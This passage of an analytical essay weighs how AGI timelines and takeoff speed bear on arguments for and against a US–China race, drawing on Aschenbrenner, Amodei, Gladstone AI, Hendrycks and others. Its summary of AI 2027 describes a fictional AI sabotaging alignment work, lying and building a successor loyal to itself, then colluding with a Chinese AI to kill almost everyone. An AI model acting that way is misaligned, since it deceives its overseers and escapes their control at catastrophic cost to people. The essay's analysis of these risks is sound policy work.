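6. Governments alarmed enough to sign a safety treaty will also see what winning is worth. This would be as true in 2047 as in 2027.
7. Either side could break a treaty and quickly gain a decisive edge. This requires a fast takeoff.
8. A two-year lead leaves room for safety, and a two-month lead does not. This also requires a fast takeoff.
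9. A rival that knows it will lose will accept a deal. This depends on what the leader offers and whether the rival believes it.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of perhaps two years, use some of that time for safety work, and offer China a deal once they are clearly going to win. The 2027 date for AGI makes this urgent, but it is little evidence that a small lead would be decisive or that a treaty would fail.

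### What a lead is worth

*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

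He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so each year of lead would be worth at least ten ordinary years of progress. A lead of two or three years would then be enough to match the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. If AI only doubled the usual pace, the same lead would be worth four to six ordinary years, and a country would need to be ten to fifteen years ahead for the same advantage.

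Even if military technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a six-month lead would equal only five years of normal progress. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends on the first superintelligences being dangerous before anyone has rebuilt an army around them. He suggests that they might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, or direct small swarms of drones against its leaders. He calls this plausible, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

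The advantage would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a rival that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If he is wrong, losing the race would still be bad for the United States, but China could not simply impose its will.

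He concedes that he doesn't know what the Chinese leadership intends and that it might behave responsibly. But he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could have perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers, reliable lie detection and surveillance of everyone, so no coup or uprising could ever succeed. In the terms of the 2013 race model, this is a case for very high enmity, and someone with less enmity could accept his forecast and still prefer to stay out of the race.

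### Where the American lead would come from

Aschenbrenner thinks China could outbuild the United States and steal any technology it could not invent. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, and Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the price. China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

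American laboratories led in algorithms, and Situational Awareness argued that within a few years this lead might be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the finished model. The essay called for the government to help secure the laboratories before they leaked key breakthroughs in the following 12 to 24 months.

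The most urgent proposal in *Situational Awareness* is about secrecy more than speed. If China can copy American models, faster American research also speeds up China, and the gap stays the same. Good security widens the gap even if American laboratories go no faster. Good security would also help a government that wanted to slow down, because a rival could not use the delay to catch up with stolen work.

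Patel doubted that a long lead was possible. He pointed out that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, and said rivals would catch up anyway if companies deployed AI gradually. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States could be two years ahead if it protected its secrets. He argued that even a six-month lead would matter because AI might go from human level to vastly superhuman within a year, an answer that works only if takeoff is fast.

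### Why he rejects a treaty

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" for two reasons. The first is that the American and Chinese governments would sign only if they took AGI seriously, but then they would also realize that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. They would therefore want to win the race even as they saw the need for a treaty.

This depends on what alarms the governments, but not on a date. In Grace's games, a government that puts the chance of destruction above 45% prefers not to build if its rival holds back, even if it fully understands what it would gain by winning. Winning becomes less attractive to a government that fears losing control, and more attractive to one that fears a rival's weapons. Aschenbrenner mostly has the fear of a rival's weapons in mind. In the *IIIc. Superalignment* section of *Situational Awareness*,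 he writes that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk and that he had argued strongly against an AI pause.

His other reason is breakout, when one party to an agreement secretly or suddenly resumes development. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he compares AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts, but each kept thousands of weapons. If one side had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few would have a huge advantage. He thinks agreements made during rapid technological change are similarly unstable, and cites the naval limits that followed the First World War.

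The comparison shows that an AI treaty would work only if the parties had enough time to notice cheating and respond before the cheater won. If one side took five months to find a secret project, it would have a month left to respond if the project needed six months to reach superintelligence, and more than four years if it needed five years. Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how long detection would take, and he limits his claim to "the early phase around superintelligence", when he expects progress to be fastest. An agreement that stopped both sides well short of AGI would leave a cheater further to go, which would give the other side more time to respond.

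He also asks how well climate treaties have worked, since climate seems to him a much easier problem. That is a fair warning about diplomacy in general, but the incentives are different because a country that secretly burns more coal does not risk creating something it can't control.

### Spending the lead

Although he opposes a pause, Aschenbrenner expects the United States to need some delays. He imagines stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or moving much of the computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. This resembles the surgical pause that some people proposed in 2023.

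Today's main method of alignment relies on people judging whether a model behaved well, which works only while they can understand what it did. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a language it invented, nobody can tell whether the code contains a back door. Developers would have to find new methods, with help from AI systems they only partly trusted. Aschenbrenner thinks this is solvable and that "it should all be doable" if progress continues step by step, but he is frightened of having to do it in less than a year.

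A fast takeoff leaves developers less time to find mistakes, so the extra time a lead provides is more useful. If the takeoff would take one year at full speed, a country with a two-month lead could stretch it to 14 months and still finish level with its rival, and a country with a two-year lead could take three years. If the takeoff would take ten years at full speed, a two-year lead would add only a fifth more time.

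But if a country uses its whole two-year lead for safety, it no longer has the advantage it needs to impose terms on anyone. Aschenbrenner suggests using only part of the lead, and he doesn't calculate how much would be enough for safety and how much for imposing terms.

### The deal at the end

*Situational Awareness* supports some international agreements. In *IV. The Project*, it proposes a close alliance of democracies to develop superintelligence, modelled on the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. It also proposes a wider arrangement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation system, that would include countries that are not democracies. Countries in this wider group would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. In return, they would share the peaceful benefits, and the alliance would promise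 not to attack them with superintelligence.

The United States would make China its offer once it was clear that the United States would win. Situational Awareness argues that Chinese leaders would by then know they had no better option, and that a deal would be preferable to a last attempt to sabotage the American project. Elsewhere, it warns that there may be only a short period before the leader pulls away for good, and that rivals will have a strong incentive to attack the leader's computing clusters in that time.

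The timing causes at least two problems. If takeoff lasts a year, the winner may stop needing a deal only weeks after it becomes clear who the winner is. China would also have to trust the United States to leave it alone once the United States had complete dominance, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that anyone with such power will find it hard to resist using it. Stafford and Trager's model of technology races supports these doubts, because its bargain fails when the prize is large and the gap between the rivals is too great.

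A fast takeoff could therefore be a reason to negotiate earlier. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. As long as neither side knows who will win, each could benefit from an agreement that protects the loser. Aschenbrenner's objection about breakout would still apply to any promise to stop development, but less to a promise to share the benefits.

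### A prediction and a recommendation

The Project is Aschenbrenner's name for an American government effort to build superintelligence. He expects the mood in Washington to change in 2026 or 2027, as AI starts to automate office work and first shows frightening abilities. He forecasts that the Project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029, and that superintelligence will exist by 2030. The AI companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, so the government would not have to nationalize them.

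Situational Awareness argues that governments will not leave the most powerful weapon in history to a start-up, just as they would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. It calls this main claim "not normative, but descriptive". It expects a shift like the one during the COVID-19 pandemic, which American officials at first dismissed. Within weeks, the country shut down and Congress spent more than 10% of national income. The paper expresses little confidence that the government would be competent.

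Still, he also calls The Project the only sane option and says that if it is inevitable, it had better start early. That recommendation doesn't follow from the prediction alone. An early start gives officials time to improve security and learn about the technology, but it may also alert China, and critics would say that arguments like his help create the race they describe. His claim to be describing events rather than recommending them applies only to the government project, and his statement that the United States must win is a recommendation.

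### If the date or the takeoff were different

Aschenbrenner concedes in *Situational Awareness* that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly". He fears that in an intelligence explosion, officials would have to make decisions from week to week with unclear evidence, as in a war, and could not spend years on evaluations and safety standards. This concern is about the speed of development, so it would apply to a fast takeoff in any decade.

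The table applies his reasoning to four cases. Early AGI means about 2027 and late AGI means the 2040s. A fast takeoff lasts about a year and a slow one about a decade.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | A short lead could be decisive. A treaty is fragile. The laboratories need better security at once. | A short lead is unlikely to be decisive. Regulation and a treaty are more workable. The laboratories still need better security soon. |
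| Late AGI | A short lead could be decisive when AGI arrives, and a treaty would be fragile then. There is little reason to speed up now. | A short lead is unlikely to be decisive. Regulation and a treaty have the most time to work. Little of the case for racing is left. |

If AGI arrives early and takeoff is fast, Aschenbrenner's conclusions follow, provided his other premises are right. Even then, the United States would have only about three years to turn whatever lead it had in 2024 into a safe one, which is why he emphasizes preventing theft so strongly.

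If AGI comes late but takeoff is still fast, the danger is only postponed, because whoever is ahead at that point could still gain a decisive advantage. But a lead in 2024 is weak evidence of who will be ahead in 2045, and governments would have two decades to study alignment, build ways of checking on each other and agree on limits before anyone is close to AGI. The extra time helps only if they use it, because an agreement they begin to discuss at the last moment would face all of Aschenbrenner's objections.

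If AGI came early but takeoff were slow, the first automated researchers would arrive in 2027 and superintelligence would take another ten years. Altman had called this combination the safest. Developers could fix problems as they appeared, regulators could learn from experience, and a country that caught its rival cheating would have time to respond. Although AGI would arrive when Aschenbrenner predicts, his arguments about breakout and a two-month lead would be much weaker. There would still be some danger that one side would gradually gain a decisive advantage.

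If AGI is late and takeoff is slow, Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent dictatorship still applies, and there is still reason to protect dangerous models from theft. A democratic lead would still be worth having, but for the same reasons as a lead in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles. He describes American leadership in those technologies as highly desirable but not strictly necessary.

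## October 2024 to spring 2025: the deadline in other national-security essays

In the ten months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, several other people urged the United States to stay ahead of China, including the head of a leading AI company and two security consultants. Three more writers had similar fears but advised against a crash programme. All of them thought AI could become powerful enough to decide which country dominated the others, but they differed in how much of their advice depended on this happening soon.

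### From a possible date to a deadline

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, described how AI could improve the world if everything went well. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre. This is a higher bar than matching ordinary workers. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He then set timing aside and wrote about the five to ten years after it arrives.

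Amodei rejected the idea that such AI would transform the world within days, because experiments, factories and clinical trials take time however clever the researchers are. He guessed that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and was very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year. In a footnote, he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine.

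His political advice resembled Aschenbrenner's. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer. He thought a clear advantage might be enough even if it was temporary.

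Little of this argument depends on the year. If democracies need to be ahead when powerful AI arrives, they need to be ahead whether that happens in 2026 or 2036. Their lead also has to give them a meaningful advantage. Amodei's estimate for biology implies progress about ten times faster than usual. If military technology advanced at that pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 ordinary years, roughly the advantage that Aschenbrenner thought the coalition had in the Gulf War. But armies have to build and test weapons, so Amodei's reasons for doubting an instant transformation apply to them too.

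The date became much more important in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. Shares in the chip company Nvidia fell by about 17%, and many people took R1 as evidence that American limits on chip exports had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the limits now mattered even more. He predicted that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that companies would most likely do it in 2026 or 2027.

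If China obtained millions of chips, Amodei wrote, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time. He did not know how long that would last, but he suggested that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems.

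This is hard to reconcile with his October footnote, where he played down the effects of AI that improves AI. Both claims could be true if AI gets smarter quickly but takes years to change the physical world. But then a lead in AI would also take years to become a lead in weapons, and China would have those years to catch up.

In March 2025, in advice to the White House's science office, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It also wrote, without qualification, that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which would end in January 2029. In a summary on its website, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei had said there only that it could come that early and might take much longer.

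The firmer wording meant that officials could not leave the problem to their successors, and it also led to larger requests. Anthropic projected that training one leading model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new supply for the AI industry by then. It also wanted the government to test models for dangerous capabilities, help AI companies protect their models from spies, and tighten export controls. After the administration published its AI Action Plan, Anthropic welcomed the plan's measures on infrastructure and testing but still called for strict export controls.

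Some people who worried about AI doubted the 2027 date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It also said that AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years, and that society was massively underprepared. On that forecast, it is still worth learning to test models and protect them from theft, but there is less reason to insist on 50 gigawatts by 2027.

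### Security that takes longer than the forecast

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the government could run such a project. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at AI companies. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab, so the United States had no real lead until it secured them.

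Their main difficulty was time. The people they interviewed gave these estimates:

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Protect AI models from most operations by the most capable states | At least 1.5 to 2 years |
| Protect them from those states' top-priority operations | Longer, and almost certainly in newly built data centres |
| Build a data centre | Often well over a year |
| Build a large gas power plant | 5 to 7 years, or just over 2 without permit and supply delays |
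| Move critical supply chains to the United States or its allies | Years |

When Harris and Harris published in April 2025, researchers at the laboratories were telling them that AI would be able to do most software engineering within a year. Harris and Harris wanted security good enough for training runs between 2026 and 2028. If work on the first item in the table had begun in April 2025, it would have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The estimate for gas plants is also a problem for Anthropic, because even a plant begun in March 2025 and built at the faster rate would not have produced power until about the middle of 2027.

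They therefore advised the government to start work before deciding whether to have a national project. Companies cannot easily add security to a finished building or chip, so construction of a fully secure data centre might need to start within months. For power, they proposed picking a site, exempting it from regulations and installing large gas turbines, ignoring carbon emissions in the short term. They also wanted to start immediately on moving production of transformers, cooling equipment and networking parts out of China.

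Some of the weaknesses they found were cheap to exploit. A special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data centre. The data centre's head of security told them it would take at least six months to get the site running again. Fixing the design would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. That is worth doing on almost any timeline, whereas rebuilding a supply chain in a hurry makes sense only if it will be needed soon.

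Despite their urgency, Harris and Harris recommended delaying China's progress and securing American research before pushing ahead to superintelligence. Without that security, they reasoned, faster American research would help China at least as much as the United States. If superintelligence had been a year away, the United States could not have secured its research in time, and racing would have risked handing superintelligence to China. On their reasoning, a race is close to pointless if the timeline is very short, and becomes easier to win as the timeline lengthens.

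Harris and Harris had other doubts about haste. Alignment researchers usually told them that the chance of losing control of superintelligence was between 10% and 80%. Some laboratory employees thought that managers under pressure would patch over a warning sign instead of investigating it. Harris and Harris wanted the project to have a way to halt after a security breach or a failure of control, set up before anyone needed it. They also hoped that better intelligence about Chinese progress would give the United States the option, which it lacked, of not building superintelligence at all.

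They did not think an agreement could provide that choice soon, because verifying China's compliance would require technology, such as tamper-proof monitoring on chips, that they judged to be years away. They suggested that the national project help develop it. More time would weaken this objection but not their second one. No national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they cited Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles as a reason for distrust.

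### Deterrence instead of a deadline

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, shared many of these fears but drew a different conclusion. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both of whom had earlier argued that China would not wait for the United States. The three thought superintelligence could give one country overwhelming power, help terrorists build weapons, or escape human control. Like Aschenbrenner, they thought automated research might fit a decade of progress into a year.

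They nevertheless opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. They argued that a project large enough to build superintelligence would be hard to hide, and that a rival who feared being dominated or dying in an accident would sabotage it, first covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and if necessary by bombing the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists in outline and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing which actions would provoke which responses and by placing data centres far from cities.

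Their strategy has two other parts. Governments would keep dangerous models and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they do with nuclear material. The United States would also compete, without seeking a monopoly, by making more of its own chips, since it depends heavily on Taiwan for them, and by adopting AI in its armed forces.

None of this depends on AGI arriving in a particular year. Deterrence works if each side can see and damage the other's project, and the cheap attack Harris and Harris described suggests that at least the damage was already easy in 2025. They wanted to fix that weakness. Doing so would make the United States safer from sabotage, but China would be less able to stop an American bid for dominance and would have more reason to act early. Harris and Harris acknowledged that mutual sabotage might produce a new balance between the powers,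 though they thought it could be unstable.

Takeoff speed matters more to deterrence than the date AGI arrives. If the last step to superintelligence takes five years, a rival can watch, complain and gradually sabotage the project, whereas in two months it may have to attack based on a guess. A later AGI would give governments more time to agree on limits, but also more time to hide or protect data centres, so longer timelines do not clearly make deterrence easier.

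### What each text does with the date

| | Forecast | Expected takeoff | What the deadline rules out | Prescription | If AGI comes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Possibly 2026, possibly much later | A century of biology in 5 to 10 years | Little, since he sets timing aside | Democracies lead, then offer terms | He assumes it comes reasonably soon |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Most likely 2026–2027 | Very rapid science, and a lead that may compound | China making competitive chips in time | Tighter export controls | He gives no separate advice |
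| Anthropic, March 2025 | As soon as late 2026 or 2027, and before 2029 | A "rapid technological transition" | Ordinary delays in building power supply | Testing, security, chip controls and 50 gigawatts | It treats arrival before 2029 as settled |
| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | No guarantee, but perhaps within a few years | Automated research that speeds itself up | Adding security later, or relying on verification now | Delay China, secure the laboratories, then build | Secure the laboratories anyway, and develop verification |
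| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025 | No year on which the argument depends | Perhaps a decade of progress in a year | Nothing; sabotage is the obstacle to a crash project | Deterrence, non-proliferation and competition | Much the same |

The essays with the most confident forecasts give the least advice about what to do if those forecasts are wrong. Harris and Harris, who admit that superintelligence might not come soon, list measures that would be useful anyway. Such advice matters to a government that has to choose a policy before it knows when superintelligence will arrive, because a badly sited data centre or a hasty waiver of a rule may last for decades.

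### Export controls as a bet on timing

The expected date of powerful AI most directly affects the advice on export controls. These controls limit how much computing power China can buy, but they also give it a reason to make its own. In the short run the first effect is larger, because a country cannot build a leading chip industry in two or three years. Amodei's argument depends on this. He wrote in a footnote that China's own chips would not be able to compete with American ones "any time soon", which was a safe enough assumption if powerful AI was due in 2026 or 2027 but is much less safe if it is due in 2040.

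DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought that some had been smuggled, that China had bought others before a ban, and that the rest were a type the United States still allowed. He did not think this meant the controls had failed, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Anthropic raised a similar point about a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. A smuggler would need about 30 such orders to match DeepSeek's stock, but nearly 600 to collect a million chips.

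But the barrier falls over time. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability drops about fourfold a year. If powerful AI needed two million chips in 2027, and the number needed fell as fast as the cost, it would need 500,000 in 2028, 125,000 in 2029 and about 31,000 in 2030. The chips DeepSeek had in January 2025 would be enough less than three years after the Americans built powerful AI.

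Amodei answers that American companies would benefit from the same savings and spend them on smarter models, so China would still be behind. That is a good reply if the aim is to preserve a lead. But it means that controls can only delay a Chinese AGI by a few years, so they decide who dominates only if a few years are enough. The argument therefore depends on a fast takeoff as well as an early date for AGI.

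An example with invented numbers shows how much the forecast matters. Suppose the controls increase the American lead for eight years, and after that reduce it because they have pushed China into building a larger chip industry. The chance that AGI arrives while the controls still help is then:

| Forecast | Chance of AGI within eight years |
|---|---|
| Median of ten years, bell curve with a standard deviation of three years | 25% |
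| Median of ten years, same chance every year | 43% |
| High peak this decade, then a long tail, as in the earlier example based on Aschenbrenner's reasoning | 67% |

The first two forecasts have the same median, but the controls are much more likely to prove worthwhile under the second. A government that accepted the first forecast might still want the controls if it thought the early scenarios were far more dangerous than the late ones.

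Supporters of controls can also dispute that controls eventually backfire. Harris and Harris thought China was already doing all it could to make its own chips, in which case the controls gave it little extra motive. They also reported that DeepSeek's chief executive had named the controls as the main limit on Chinese progress. Governments can also restrict chipmaking machines, which slows the industry that China would need. But a ban on foreign chips gives Chinese manufacturers guaranteed customers, even if the government's ambitions stay the same. Harris and Harris noted that Huawei and other Chinese companies appeared to be making progress.

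Theft is a separate threat to the policy. Anthropic warned that China could undermine all the controls by stealing a single leading model, because it would gain the results of computing power it had been unable to buy. Harris and Harris were a little less pessimistic, because a country still needs chips to run a stolen model and the United States might get better results from the same model by running it on more chips.

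Amodei and Anthropic continued to support chip controls as the date moved. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived, again centre on them. In January 2026, when Semafor reported that Amodei thought such AI could be two years away, he still wanted them. The same month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that the United States was moving to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and that Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The argument for controls changes little if transformative AI arrives a year or two later than expected, since Chinese chips might still be behind. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek does not consider a delay of fifteen years, which would be a real test of the argument.

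Chip controls do not commit a country to racing. If China has fewer chips, an American government that wanted to slow down would have less reason to fear being overtaken. It could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits on both sides. Amodei wanted to use the lead to offer terms from a position of strength, but a government could make the same offer before anyone had built powerful AI.

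## 2024 to 2025: writers who expect AGI soon and reject the race

Other writers thought AGI might arrive about as early as Aschenbrenner predicted, but they wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Most expected the winner of a race to lose control of what it had built. For them, a short timeline meant there was little time left to stop.

### Stopping while it is still possible

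ControlAI, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and proposes how to prevent this for at least 20 years. Countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They would then create international bodies so that these controls could withstand rogue developers and rivalry between states. Scientists would use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and design powerful AI that people can control.

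In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an interview with ControlAI's director, the host gives the plan's estimate that superintelligence is three to 15 years away. The plan's urgency comes from this forecast. A successful 20-year ban would gain 17 years if superintelligence is three years away, and five if it is 15 years away. If it were 30 years away, the ban would expire before it stopped anyone, unless governments renewed it.

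Stopping immediately is risky because the first country to do so would act before any international body could check on its rivals. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who had already argued against developing superhuman general-purpose AI in *Close the Gates* (2023), suggested a way to limit this risk in his later essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes that the US government ask companies to stop any training run above 10^27 operations, about 50 times what GPT-4 needed. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it may lift the pause if they refuse. The United States would then risk only the progress it gave up while waiting for their answer.

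The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Its 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, called for the United States and China to lead a halt under a draft treaty that would limit training runs and track chips. They had a different reason for urgency, since they thought the treaty would be enough if governments adopted it right away but that further advances in AI could weaken it.

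Inspectors can find a large data centre far more easily than a small one, but training a model of a given ability takes fewer chips each year. MIRI's plan therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. On this argument, waiting makes a halt harder to enforce even if AGI is further away than MIRI fears, because developers would use the extra time to lower the cost of dangerous AI while diplomats negotiated.

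Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, but they argue that racing is riskier. That argument is convincing only to someone who already thinks loss of control is fairly likely.

### AI 2027's two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how a race might go. Kokotajlo later lengthened his timeline, according to the Irish Examiner (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

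In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4 in September 2027. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and makes about a year's progress in algorithms every week. The company's safety researchers then find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work. They want to stop using it, but an invented Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. At OpenBrain's pace, two months is worth about eight years of ordinary progress, so even a brief pause looks like giving up the lead. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

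In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of people. China falls three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the American president sees no reason to stop while he is winning. The government and the armed forces come to rely on the new system. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a supposed peace treaty that is really a deal between themselves, and in 2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone.

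In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. They replace it with a weaker system that reasons in plain English, so people can see when it is plotting. The new system makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. By January 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned system, and by April it has a superintelligence that does what its owners want.

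Two votes separate the race ending, in which humanity goes extinct, from the slowdown ending, in which it survives. The slowdown ending also requires OpenBrain to catch Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would not. OpenBrain's researchers must then solve alignment in about three months. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic one and says that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

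The slowdown ending is also a race. The United States uses its lead to work on safety, regains the lead with more chips, and chooses to defeat China before the two sides reach a deal. This is close to what Aschenbrenner recommended. DeepCent suspects its model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts an alignment method that doesn't work. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they prefer the choice to slow down but do not recommend the rest of that ending.

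In the story, a whistleblower tells the public about Agent-4 in October 2027, and in the race ending December is probably the last month when people could still have taken back control. Two months is too short to invent inspections or negotiate a treaty. China asks for a mutual slowdown in both endings, but each time it is behind or afraid of falling behind, and the United States is reluctant to give up its advantage. This supports Forethought's advice to make agreements before anyone knows who will win.

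The group published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes it as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of within a few years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade. The plan slows takeoff more than it delays useful AI, since only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

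### How winning could be self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that supporters of racing make, and argue that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating if both were true. The first is that whichever country builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman take no position on when superintelligence will arrive.

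Katzke and Futerman think a race could start a war because, like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, they think a rival would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The rival might gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. If China did not understand what superintelligence could do, it would not attack, but then the United States would have no need to race against it. Secrecy would also help, but a project of this size would use too much power and too many chips to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but this would require a very close race.

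This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs a lead of about two years. Without a clear lead, the United States has no time for caution, but having one gives China a reason to attack. Security that stops China from keeping up by stealing American research also gives it more reason to use force.

America's nuclear weapons deter China now and might continue to, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a government facing permanent domination might prefer the risk of a limited war. They cite a war game about AI races in which countries that were behind regularly fought the leader. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players don't have to live with the results.

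The winner could also lose control of its superintelligence. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To overpower every other country and all of their AI systems, it would probably have to improve very quickly, because if it improved slowly, rivals would either keep up or see that they were losing and intervene. But rapid improvement leaves the least time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones may stop working.

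Someone who wants to race because they expect a fast takeoff therefore can't dismiss the danger by assuming a slow one. Katzke and Futerman show that the prize and the danger are connected, but they don't estimate how large the danger is. A fast takeoff might raise the chance of losing control from 1% to 5%, or from 20% to 80%, and the right policy would be very different in each case.

Even if the United States won the race and kept control, a few people would run the project, perhaps in one company or one part of the national security establishment. They would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over the rest of the world, which would make a coup much easier. A race increases this danger because the project has to be quick and secret, which limits public scrutiny. Aschenbrenner hopes that American constitutional checks and balances would hold, but Katzke and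 Futerman doubt that any institution could restrain people with such power. Their doubt weakens the argument that racing protects democracy, although someone could still prefer an American project with weak checks to a Chinese one with none.

### How much trust restraint requires

Supporters of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, like the last of Grace's games. The table gives the payoffs to one country, using numbers from *Against racing to AGI* for the prisoner's dilemma and from Katzke and Futerman for the trust dilemma.

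| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's table fits their argument only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the column, so the numbers here follow that reading.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than holding back if the rival holds back and two points more if the rival races, so racing is better whether or not a side trusts its rival. In the trust dilemma, racing scores eight points less than holding back if the rival holds back and one point more if the rival races. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which equals 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if 10*q* > 1 + *q*, which means *q* is above one in nine,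 about 11%.

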